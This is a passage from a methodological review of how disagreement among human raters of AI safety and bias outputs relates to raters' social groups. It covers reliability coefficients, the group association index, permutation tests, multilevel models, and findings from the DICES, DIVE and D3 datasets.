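With yes-or-no labels, the model also can't fully separate differences in threshold from differences in reading. In the last column of the table, the raters differ only in strictness, but more of that difference falls in the residual than in the rater term, because strict and lenient raters agree on obvious cases and disagree only on borderline ones. The same thing happens between groups in Table 1, where a quarter of the variation falls under item by group although group A may simply be stricter.

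Rasch models, which come from educational testing, avoid this problem by placing texts and thresholds on one continuous scale. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applies one to ten survey questions about each comment, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses the same approach. With a single yes-or-no question, the model reduces to

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − α,

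where p is the probability that a rater says "biased", θ is how biased the output is and α is the rater's threshold. For a borderline output with θ = 1, a rater with a threshold of 0 says "biased" 73 percent of the time and a rater with a threshold of 2 says it 27 percent of the time. For a blatant one with θ = 5, the figures are 99 and 95 percent.

If raters differ only in their thresholds, a stricter rater is more likely than a lenient one to object to any given output. The raters in Table 2 do not fit this pattern. Real raters can differ both in their thresholds and in how they read a text. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) distinguishes how readily people apply several emotion labels from which neighbouring emotions they tend to merge. A poor fit to a Rasch model may therefore mean that a rater was careless or that they read some texts differently. The 2020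 hate speech study used fit statistics, among other checks, to remove poor raters, which could also remove careful raters who read some texts unusually.

All these estimates depend on the study's design. If the A raters judge only replies about migrants and the B raters judge only the rest, researchers cannot separate the effect of group from the effect of item. Bayerl and Paul therefore recommend having every rater judge every item where possible. If each group has only one rater, researchers cannot distinguish that rater's personal reading from the group's.

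Small panels can make results unreliable even without group differences between raters. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emojis that language models had produced for 290 items. Differences in the raters' overall scoring accounted for 29 percent of the random variation, and their different reactions to particular items accounted for another 23 percent. Claude-3-Haiku ranked third with all three raters included, first when one was removed, and last when another was removed. By the paper's calculations, the benchmark would need 27 raters to reach a conventional standard of reliability, and with only three raters, no number of additional items would be enough.

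### One shared truth or individual truths

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement and ask whether raters are measuring the same thing. In the shared-truth version of their model, each item has a true label, and three things affect whether a rater gives it: the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendencies and momentary lapses. The individual-truth version lets the truth vary between people:

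μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared interpretation of item j, and δᵢⱼ is rater i's stable departure from it. For the "inspirational" reply, δ would be large for a rater who always finds the word demeaning in that context. If a rater marked the reply demeaning by mistake, that would count as a momentary lapse and not as part of δ.

Three analyses of the VariErr data tested the idea. Each estimated how much the odds of an event varied between items and between raters.

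| Event | Variance between items | Variance between raters | Variance between pairs of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | not estimated |
| A rater rejects their own earlier label | 0.00 | 1.41 | not estimated |
| A rater accepts a label and its reason | 0.94 | 1.16 for the person judging, 0.02 for the label's author | 0.23 |

Whether a label departed from the consensus depended most on the item. When the standard was instead each rater's own later judgement, nearly all the structured variation was between raters. Ambiguous items, on which raters had accepted more than one label, had nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but the odds of raters later rejecting their own labels were about a third lower on those items. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the task better than a single shared truth does.

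The results support the more modest conclusion that a single shared truth is not enough. Chew and colleagues' formal criterion for individual truths is that the variances for authors and pairs should be much larger than the variance for items. In the third analysis, the author and pair variances total 0.25, while the item variance is 0.94. The variance between judges is larger, but it measures each judge's threshold for accepting reasons in general, and judges with different thresholds can still have the same truth in mind.

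The variance between pairs is better evidence, because it means some raters accept particular colleagues' labels unusually often. However, the 16 pairs include the four in which people judged their own labels, so part of the variance may come from raters favouring their own reasons. Each of the other two analyses depends on a prior choice of whose standard counts, so comparing them can't show which standard is right. The ninefold figure is also partly circular, because an item with several accepted labels gives raters more acceptable ways to depart from the consensus.

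The data have further limits. VariErr's items came from a collection chosen for disagreement, and none concerned social bias. In the analysis of departures from the consensus, the two "trials" per label are two ways of scoring the same label, not repeat ratings, so they can't show how consistent a rater is.

Chew and colleagues caution that stable alignment between raters does not prove that several truths exist. Two people may agree because they learned from the same examples, have the same expertise, or use the same shortcut. With only four raters, nobody can tell whether agreement between two of them reflects a social group or just those two people.

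## Measuring whether disagreement follows social groups

To find out whether disagreement follows social groups, researchers have to record each rater's group, then compare how much pairs of raters from the same group disagree with how much pairs from different groups do.

### Agreement across groups

*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) develops a coefficient for two panels, A and B, that rate the same items. Like alpha, it is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, but it compares only ratings from different panels. Dₒ is the average difference between a rating from A and a rating from B on the same item. Dₑ is the average difference between any rating from A and any rating from B, whether or not they are on the same item.

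In Table 1, the A and B raters agree completely on six outputs and disagree completely on four, so Dₒ is 0.40. The A raters say "biased" 60 percent of the time and the B raters 20 percent, so a random A rating and a random B rating differ with probability

Dₑ = (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.56.

The cross-group reliability is 1 − 0.40/0.56, or 0.29. In Table 2, Dₒ is again 0.40, but both groups say "biased" 40 percent of the time, so Dₑ is 0.48 and the reliability is 0.17. In Table 3, five of the nine cross-group pairs disagree on each of the four divided outputs, so Dₒ is 0.22 and the reliability is 0.54.

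The groups disagree equally often in Tables 1 and 2. Table 1 scores higher only because its groups use the label at different rates, which raises the disagreement expected by chance. If chance disagreement were calculated from both groups' pooled ratings, as in alpha, both tables would score 0.17. Wong and colleagues built on Cohen's kappa, which uses separate rates, because they did not want to assume that different panels are interchangeable. As a result, their coefficient partly discounts disagreement caused by a difference in strictness, a problem Hayes and Krippendorff identified in kappa.

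Wong and colleagues applied their measure to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, made by separate panels in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur.

| Emotion | Panels | Reliability within each panel | Reliability across panels | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
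| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

For sadness, raters agreed with the other city's panel almost as well as with their own. For contentment, raters within each panel agreed moderately well, but agreement between the two panels was no better than chance. A researcher with only one of these panels could not have detected the disagreement between them.

Awe shows why cross-group reliability is hard to interpret alone. The two panels agreed poorly with each other, but they also agreed poorly among themselves. The normalised version in the last column allows for this by dividing the cross-group reliability by the geometric mean of the two in-group reliabilities:

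normalised reliability = cross-group reliability / √(reliability within A × reliability within B)

A value near 1 means that raters agree about as well across the groups as their agreement within the groups allows.

### The group association index

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compare one group of raters with everyone outside it. Their group association index is

agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else.

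They recommend choosing agreement measures to suit the data, and in their main analysis they use alpha for the numerator and cross-replication reliability for the denominator. An index of 1 means group membership makes no difference to agreement. An index above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the reverse.

| | Table 1 | Table 2 | Table 3 |
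|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha within each group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Cross-group reliability | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Group association index | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.86 |

The index separates Table 3, where group membership explains little, from the other two tables. When six raters split three to three, 18 of the 20 ways to choose a trio leave both trios split two to one. Agreement within these trios is always slightly lower than agreement between them, so Table 3's value of 0.86 doesn't mean that the raters prefer outsiders' opinions.

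GRASP also offers a measure that takes each group's majority label and calculates alpha between the two sets of majorities, which gives 0.21 for all three tables. In Table 3, a two-to-one majority in group A always faces a two-to-one majority in group B, so when each group is reduced to its majority label, the groups seem as opposed as they are in Table 2. Merging labels within groups therefore hides disagreement, just as merging them across the whole panel does.

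A ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose the B raters in Table 2 changed their label for item 5 to "not biased". Cross-group reliability would fall from 0.17 to −0.09, and the index would jump from 6.0 to −11.5, which has no sensible interpretation. Real data can come close to this. The highest index that Prabhakaran and colleagues report in their main results for D3, a set of social media posts rated for offensiveness, is 2.2, for raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries. That is an in-group alpha of 0.137 divided by a cross-group reliability of 0.061. The index would be 3.3 if the cross-group reliability were 0.02 lower, and 1.7 if it were 0.02 higher. Members of this group barely agreed with one another, which the ratio does not show. Researchers should therefore report both parts of the ratio, and rely on them rather than the ratio when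 the denominator is small.

### Differences in care

Groups may also differ in how carefully they rate. Suppose all raters hold the same view of every output and consider half of the outputs biased. The A raters always record their view correctly, but the B raters record the opposite one time in five. Alpha is then 1 within group A and 0.36 within group B, and the cross-group reliability is 0.60. The index is 1.67 for A and 0.60 for B, so A appears to have a distinctive perspective even though both groups hold the same view.

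The normalised reliability handles this case correctly, since 0.60/√(1 × 0.36) is 1. But it treats all disagreement within a group as noise, so it would also discount disagreement that arose because half of the B raters held a settled minority view. Repeat ratings from the same people can distinguish noise from settled views.

Researchers do better to reduce carelessness before calculating anything. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and short sessions. Researchers can also remove unreliable raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for raters who worked unusually fast or slowly, kept giving the same answer, or disagreed with others unusually often. They then inspected these raters' answers by hand and excluded 31 raters. However, screening for disagreement can also exclude careful raters, as can the fit statistics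 in Rasch models.

### Thresholds and readings

Table 1 fits a difference in threshold, since group A objects to everything that group B objects to and more. Table 2 does not, because the A raters' labels imply that item 7 is more severe than item 9 and the B raters' labels imply the reverse, so no single scale of severity fits both. Chance is also a poor explanation. If each of the six raters independently had a 50 percent probability of objecting to each of items 7 to 10, the probability that both groups would be unanimous and disagree with each other on all four items would be (2/64)⁴, or about one in a million. At least one group must be reacting to something other than the severity that both groups perceive.

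Even Table 1 doesn't prove a difference in threshold, because items 7 to 10 might all contain an insult that only the A raters recognise. The group association index is well above 1 in both tables, so it can't settle this.

Graded ratings provide more evidence. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, separate how a group uses a scale from how it responds to severity. They assume that each item has an underlying severity, and that each rater becomes more likely to give a high score as severity rises. Nobody can observe severity directly, so they substitute either yes-or-no labels from trained raters who follow detailed guidelines or the scores of the rest of the crowd.

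For each score on the scale, they take the items a group gave that score and calculate the share that the stand-in marks as violations. If this share rises from one score to the next, the group puts items in much the same order as the stand-in, even if it gives lower scores throughout. A second measure tests whether the group gives higher scores to violations than to other items. A group that differs only in its threshold can still do well on both. Poor results may mean that a group's members read the items differently or that the stand-in missed something. For example, if the trained raters' guidelines omit the use of "inspirational" as a put-down, disabled raters who object to it will seem unresponsive to severity.

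### Shuffling the groups

Two groups can differ by chance, especially when they are small. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable because they treat every rating as independent, even when many come from the same person. Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed DICES-350, one of the two DICES sets, in which 104 people each rated the same 350 conversations. One strict rater therefore affects 350 of the 36,400 overall ratings.

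A permutation test avoids this problem. The researcher keeps each person's ratings together, shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters, and recalculates the index, repeating this many times. If group membership is unrelated to the ratings, the index for the real grouping should be similar to the shuffled values. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a value at least as extreme as the real one.

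For Table 1, there are 20 ways to choose three of the six raters as group A. Two of them give an index of 3.5: the real grouping and the same grouping with the labels swapped. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level even though the groups are perfectly divided. Rating more outputs would not lower the p-value, but adding raters could. With four raters in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.03. With five, it is 2/252, or 0.008.

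Researchers usually test many groups, which makes false positives more likely. In 20 independent comparisons with no real differences, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64 percent. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore also report which results survive the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among significant results. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest of 20 with 0.05/20, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/20, and so on. All results up to the last one that passes count as significant. In the main analysis of DICES-350, six group indices were significant before the correction and one remained significant after it.

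Prabhakaran and colleagues also limited how many combinations of identities they explored, because a researcher who tests enough of them will find some differences by chance. Some researchers consider corrections for multiple comparisons too strict for exploratory work, where they can lead researchers to miss real patterns. A reasonable compromise is to treat uncorrected results as hypotheses to test with new raters.

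A significant result also doesn't show which attribute explains the disagreement. In DICES-350, 18 of the 25 White raters were in the oldest age group and 13 of the 23 Black raters were in the youngest. A difference between Black and White raters could therefore be partly due to age.

### Multilevel models

Regression models can estimate the effects of several attributes together. Homan and colleagues used Bayesian multilevel models to analyse about 101,000 safety judgements by 252 raters on 1,340 chatbot conversations. In simplified form, their model is

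tendency to say "unsafe" = baseline + conversation + rater + race + gender + age + education + interactions with race.

The conversation and rater terms correspond to the item and rater terms in generalizability theory. The interaction terms let the effect of one identity depend on another. If women are stricter than men in one racial group and more lenient in another, the average difference between women and men may be close to zero, and a model without an interaction would miss both differences. Homan and colleagues found gender differences in opposite directions in different racial groups.

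Multilevel models also use partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose 20 percent of all ratings are "biased", and raters' true rates typically vary by about 10 percentage points around that. A rater who labels 6 of 10 outputs as biased has a raw rate of 60 percent, but a suitable model gives that rate a weight of only 10/(10 + 15) and estimates 36 percent. If the same rater labels 60 of 100 outputs as biased, the weight rises to 100/(100 + 15) and the estimate to 55 percent.

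Homan and colleagues pooled raters and conversations in this way. A model can also pool combinations of traits, such as race and gender, which keeps a group of four people from producing an extreme estimate by luck. But pooling also makes a small group with an unusual view look more like everyone else until more of its members have taken part.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each effect and updates it with the data. It produces probabilities instead of labeling each effect significant or not. For example, Homan and colleagues estimated an 89 percent probability that women and men differed in the reported direction, holding other attributes constant, but only a 38 percent probability that the difference was large.

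Homan and colleagues' main models would detect the pattern in Table 1 but could miss the one in Table 2, because detecting it requires an item-by-group term. They describe such a term but did not include it in the models they report. They did let the effect of race depend on how severe an expert had judged the conversation to be, but this would help only if the groups' objections differed in severity.

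Statistical methods cannot correct for poorly chosen categories. Homan and colleagues combined seven raters into a group called "Other": four Middle Eastern or North African people, two who did not state their race and one who chose "Other". They estimated that this group's odds of not calling a conversation safe were 2.6 times those of White raters, with a 96 percent probability that the group's odds were higher. But with such a mixed group, nobody could say whose perspective this represents. Broader categories such as "Asian" can also combine people with opposing views, and an index below 1 is one sign of this. Researchers can collect more detailed information and test smaller groups, but this requires more raters.

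### How many raters are enough

Many datasets have three to five raters per item. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, point out that five raters can at best give two groups a three-to-two split. A minority group usually gets fewer than two raters. If its members make up 10 percent of the pool and researchers assign raters at random, an item with five raters has a 59 percent probability of getting none of them and only an 8 percent probability of getting two or more, the minimum needed to measure agreement within the group. With 20 raters, the probability of getting at least two is 61 percent.

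Researchers can still find an average pattern in a large dataset by combining the few cross-group pairs from each of thousands of items. But they need to compare raters within each item first. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos show that pooling the raw ratings can cancel out differences in opposite directions, as it would in Table 2.

To find out how many raters are enough, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos repeatedly drew smaller panels from four datasets and measured how much their estimates of polarisation within groups varied. Adding raters beyond about 20 per item helped little. That number may be too low for a small group, since a random panel of 20 would include, on average, only two members of a group that makes up 10 percent of the pool. Recruiting by group solves this. D3, for example, includes ratings of every post from at least three raters in each of eight world regions.

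Other researchers have studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. They simulate two models, one that matches human ratings well and one that does slightly worse, and test which designs can tell them apart. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each when the test compared models' average scores with raters'. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that fewer ratings could be enough. For every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advise using more items to match the majority label and more raters to capture the range of opinion.

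Those simulations assumed that new people rated each item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each rating. The table shows the smallest number of ratings they tested that was enough to distinguish a model from a copy with 30 percent of its responses changed at random.

| Data and measure | Without tracking raters | Tracking raters |
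|---|---|---|
| DICES-350, range of opinion | 1,000 ratings, 40 per item | 1,000 ratings, 100 per item |
| DICES-350, majority label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item | 5,000 ratings, 40 per item |
| Toxic comments, range of opinion | 500 ratings, 9 per item | 1,000 ratings, 20 per item |
| Toxic comments, majority label | 500 ratings, 1 per item | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item |

*"Range of opinion" is the average difference between the shares of raters, and of simulated model responses, that chose each label.*

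Tracking raters tends to increase the number of ratings needed because a strict rater is strict on every item, so their effect doesn't average out as more items are added. The number also depends on how different the models are. When only 20 percent of responses were changed, the number for the first row of the table was 2,500 with tracking instead of 1,000.

These tests all compare models, not groups of raters, and the 2026 study leaves demographic groups to future work. A cautious researcher who wants separate results for each group should therefore treat the figures as minimums for each group, not for the whole panel.

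Using more raters on fewer items creates a problem for studies of social bias because biased outputs are rare. With 2,000 ratings, a researcher could have 20 raters from group A and 20 from group B judge 50 outputs, but if 5 percent of outputs are biased, those 50 would include only two or three biased ones. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest starting with a large, diverse panel to learn which groups differ on the task, then using a smaller panel that represents those groups for the rest of the data.

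## What studies of rater groups have found

People from different social groups rate model outputs differently on average, but most of the differences are small, and a rater's group is usually a poor predictor of how that person will rate a particular output. The largest studies covered safety, harm or offensiveness in general, and social bias was only part of that.

### Chatbot conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations between a chatbot and people whom researchers had asked to provoke it into an undesirable answer. Each conversation had at most five turns, and raters judged the chatbot's last reply. One set has 990 conversations and raters from the US and India. The other, DICES-350, has only US raters, each of whom judged every conversation, so it is better suited to comparing groups.

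The DICES-350 raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A rater's judgment of a conversation counts as "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any of them. By this rule, 33 percent of the ratings were "unsafe", just over 60 percent "safe", and the rest "unsure".

The questions on unfair bias asked whether the reply incites hatred against a person or group. This is much narrower than social bias, since advising old people to avoid devices with screens is stereotyping but hardly incites hatred. The published data include the answers to these questions, but the main analyses all use the combined rating, in which a rater who objected to a racist remark and one who objected to a false medical claim count as agreeing.

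Homan and colleagues print one conversation that concerns race. The user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answers that it will be there when the user returns. Sixteen of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White raters. The Black raters were younger on average, but age is unlikely to explain the gap because the oldest raters objected more often than the youngest. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans made Black raters more sensitive to this conversation. That is plausible, but they chose the conversation as an illustration, and a few gaps of this size would arise by chance among 350 conversations.

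Prabhakaran and colleagues used the group association index to look for patterns across the whole set. The index is above 1 when members of a group agree more with one another than with raters outside it.

| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | Alpha within the group | Reliability with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
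| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |

Gender made no significant difference on its own, but it did in combination with race. Agreement was unusually high among White men and unusually low among White women, so a study that recorded only race would have missed both results. Even in the most cohesive group, alpha was only 0.24, so no group came close to sharing a single view of what is unsafe.

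The index for White men was the only one that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it is based on only nine raters. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the men's cohesion to a strong preference for "safe", which they chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Alpha already adjusts for how often raters use each label, so this preference can't fully explain the cohesion, and the men must also have tended to label the same conversations "unsafe".

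Homan and colleagues used their multilevel models to analyse both DICES sets together. Their estimates imply that women's odds of not calling a conversation safe were about twice men's among South Asian raters, 1.3 times men's among White raters, and only 0.6 times men's among East Asian raters. The evidence for a difference in the gender gap is strongest between East Asian and White raters. For South Asian raters, the 95 percent interval includes a gender gap equal to that among White raters.

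Age had one of the clearest effects among the traits studied. Younger raters called more conversations unsafe, according to the paper's estimates and discussion, although one sentence in its results has this reversed. Yet in DICES-350 the association index for every age group was close to 1. These findings are compatible because a modest difference in strictness hardly changes the index when raters also disagree a lot with people their own age.

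The groups also differed in how much their ratings changed with a conversation's severity, as judged by experts. The estimated probability that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20 percent for benign conversations to 53 percent for extreme ones, but it rose by only 11 percentage points for White raters. This suggests that groups can differ in how they respond to severity as well as in overall strictness. But there were only ten Indigenous raters, from peoples as different as Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders.

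Individual raters still varied widely in strictness after the models accounted for demographics. In the final model of the full data, a rater one standard deviation stricter than average had about 2.2 times the average rater's odds of not calling a conversation safe, compared with 2.3 times in a model without demographic information. The comparison is rough because 44 raters had not reported their race, but it suggests that most of the variation in strictness was between raters in the same demographic categories.

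### Images that reflect bias

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) studied text-to-image models. Their dataset, DIVE, has 1,000 prompts with the resulting images, and 450 of these are tagged "bias". The prompts look harmless (one asks for "a group of typical scientists"), so any stereotype in the image comes from the model.

The researchers recruited at least 23 people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity, all living in the US or the UK. After they excluded careless raters, 637 remained. Each rater judged about 50 images, and each image had raters from 20 to 30 of the combinations. Raters scored how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 4.

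| Question | Men | Women | White raters | Black raters | Aged 44 and over | Aged 18–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful to you? | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| How harmful to others? | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.27 | 1.28 |

The widest gap is between Black and White raters. If one Black and one White rater each score an image on the same topic, the Black rater has a 0.57 probability of giving the higher score for personal harm, counting ties as half. A probability of 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability is 0.55 for women compared with men and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. Rastogi and colleagues report that all these differences are significant. Their tests allowed for the raters' other demographics but apparently not for each person supplying about 50 ratings, so the sizes of the differences are more informative than the p-values.

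The gaps shrank when raters judged harm to other people. The probability fell to 0.53 between Black and White raters and to 0.52 between women and men. The groups therefore differed more in their own reactions than in their beliefs about how others would react. Two bias studies could find larger or smaller group differences just because one asked "Does this offend you?" and the other asked "Does this demean a group?"

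Overall alpha was 0.24. The most cohesive raters were Black people aged 18 to 27, with an alpha of 0.33 among themselves and a reliability of 0.24 with everyone else, which gives an association index of 1.38. The index was 1.29 for Black raters aged 28 to 43 and 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. The results for the two younger groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, while the result for the oldest group was not significant. As in DICES-350, combining two traits revealed more than either trait alone, though here the traits were ethnicity and age.

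Some results for other groups are hard to interpret because of how the researchers defined the groups. The "East Asian" group included people who had described themselves as Middle Eastern, and the "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians. An index of 0.98 for "East Asian" raters is therefore weak evidence about whether people from, say, Korea share a view.

Rastogi and colleagues also estimated how often the choice of raters would change the verdict on an image. They drew five ratings at random from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and noted which images only one set flagged as unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and kept the images where this happened in at least half of the draws. The South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged between 24 and 28 bias images that the other raters passed, or about one image in 18. White raters passed 17 bias images that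 the others flagged.

Women flagged more images than men in every category, and flagged most of the images that men flagged. As in Table 1, a difference in their thresholds for flagging could explain much of this.

Group membership probably matters less often in an ordinary sample than these numbers suggest. All the images came from a contest to make models produce unsafe pictures, and the researchers gave priority to images on which earlier judges had disagreed. Those judges were the contestant, who had submitted the image as unsafe, and five raters trained in safety policy.

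The same selection affects the paper's claim that trained raters and automated filters have a blind spot for bias. A majority of the trained raters and two automated filters all passed 307 of the 450 bias images, including many that DIVE's raters considered harmful. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) likewise reports that diverse raters flagged images that reflected societal biases but that experts had rated safe. However, a majority of the trained raters had called 53 percent of the original collection unsafe, compared with 24 percent of the images chosen for DIVE. By favouring disputed images, the researchers had raised the share that trained raters had passed. DIVE therefore can't show how common it is for trained raters to pass images that its own raters consider harmful, although it does show that this happens.

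In DICES-350, the experts were stricter than the majority of raters. They called 30 percent of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and 4 percent safe when the majority called them unsafe. Trained raters are therefore not always more lenient than the public.

### Offensive posts in 21 countries

The D3 dataset, apparently also known as D3CODE, allows comparison across countries. It contains 4,554 social media posts, which 4,309 people from eight world regions scored for offensiveness. Prabhakaran and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more out of 5 as "offensive". People wrote these posts, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about model outputs.

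| Region | Alpha within the region | Reliability with everyone else | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.22 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.04 |
| China and culturally related countries | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.00 |

The first three indices remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Region mattered more than gender, for which the indices were 1.02 for women and 0.98 for men. But even the most cohesive regions had an alpha of about 0.14, so replacing a mixed panel with one from a single region would still produce very unreliable labels.

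The age results show why a regional average can mislead. In the Indian cultural sphere, both younger and middle-aged raters agreed less with people of their own age and region than with outsiders, with indices of 0.63 and 0.60. Something other than region and age divided these raters.

### Attitudes and experience

An earlier study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), examined why raters differ by comparing their demographics, attitudes and beliefs with their toxicity ratings of social media posts. According to Homan and colleagues, 641 people rated the same 15 posts in one part of the study, and 173 people rated about 600 posts in the other, with six ratings per post. The posts were anti-Black, vulgar, or written in African American English.

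Raters' characteristics correlated with how often they flagged the anti-Black posts, but less with their ratings of the other two kinds. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite the study as evidence that attitudes towards racism affect how people label racist language. An attitude can therefore affect ratings of one kind of text much more than ratings of another, and averaging over all kinds would understate its effect on the first.

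Belonging to a group that is often a target of abuse can also affect how a person rates toxicity. According to Aroyo and colleagues, a 2022 study by Nitesh Goyal and others found that African American raters and LGBTQ raters each gave significantly different toxicity ratings from people in neither group. Deepak Kumar and others (2021) collected ratings of social media posts from 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ raters were more likely to call a post toxic. In the same study, people who often saw others being targeted by toxic content were less likely to call a post toxic, so we can't assume that more exposure always makes people stricter. Perhaps some of these raters had become used to such content, or compared each post with worse ones they had seen.

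### Evidence that demographics predict little

Other researchers have tried to predict how individuals will label a text, and demographics have often predicted this poorly. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues review several such results in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024). Matthias Orlikowski and others (2023) built a model of individual raters' hate speech labels with an extra component for each demographic group. They found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each used on its own, did not predict disagreement effectively. Laura Biester and others (2022) found no significant gender differences on several language tasks. Eve Fleisig and others (2023) found that race was important for predicting disagreement about hate speech, but that gender and education were not. Information about raters' social media use and whether they considered toxic content online a problem improved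 predictions greatly.

The findings on gender are less contradictory than they look. DIVE found only a small average difference between women and men. In Homan and colleagues' data, the difference changed direction between racial groups, so a comparison of all women with all men could miss it. Orlikowski's model could also miss such a difference, at least where it used one attribute at a time.

In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) analysed labels for 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had marked as sexist or not. They used a mixed-effects model to estimate separate effects for tweets, raters and demographic traits, and concluded that demographic factors account for 8 percent of the variance in the labels.

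Their own estimates don't support that figure. When researchers model yes-or-no answers, they conventionally add a fixed residual variance of 3.29 for chance variation in each answer. With that added, the published variances divide as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33.72 | 79% |
| Raters | 5.54 | 13% |
| Language | 0.30 | 1% |
| Residual | 3.29 | 8% |

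*The shares are calculated from the published variances and add up to 101 percent because of rounding.*

In Mohammadi and colleagues' variance table, tweets, raters and language together explain 92 percent of the variance, and the other 8 percent is residual. The table has no share for demographics because the model estimates demographic effects separately from these four components. Mohammadi and colleagues are therefore wrong to attribute the 92 percent to tweets and the 8 percent to demographics and residual error. The 13 percent for raters measures how much they differed after the model had allowed for their demographics.

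These variances do not prove that the demographic effects were small, and some estimates were large. Black raters had 5.5 times the odds of White raters of calling a tweet sexist, and raters in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those in Europe. The two estimates have to be read together because, for a Black rater living in Africa, they multiply to about 0.3. The model therefore predicts lower odds for this person than for a White rater in Europe, although the estimate for Black raters alone suggests the opposite.

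The study also provides good evidence that the tweet itself affected the label far more than who rated it, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to use such labels to measure sexism. It also shows that an apparent gender difference can depend on the statistical model. In a simpler model that treated every label as independent, women were significantly more likely than men to call a tweet sexist. The difference was no longer significant once the model allowed for repeated labels from the same people and on the same tweets. Some early reports of group differences may have come from ignoring this repetition.

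But this model, like Homan and colleagues' main models, has no item-by-group term, so it could miss a pattern like the one in Table 2.

### How a real difference can predict so little

Suppose 800 people, half from group A and half from group B, judge a reply that praises Asian students as naturally good at mathematics. Some people in both groups object to any generalisation about an ethnic group, even a flattering one.

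| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Object to all such generalisations | 200 people, of whom 150 say "biased" | 100 people, of whom 75 say "biased" |
| Do not object to all of them | 200 people, of whom 30 say "biased" | 300 people, of whom 45 say "biased" |
| Total who say "biased" | 180 of 400 (45%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

The difference of 15 percentage points is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and is about as large as the widest gap in DIVE. If one person from each group rates the reply, the rater from group A gives the stricter rating with a probability of 0.575, counting ties as half.

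Yet knowing a rater's group doesn't help predict that person's answer. Most people in both groups say "not biased", so that is the best guess with or without knowing the group, and it is right for 500 of the 800 people, or 62.5 percent. Group membership accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in the answers.

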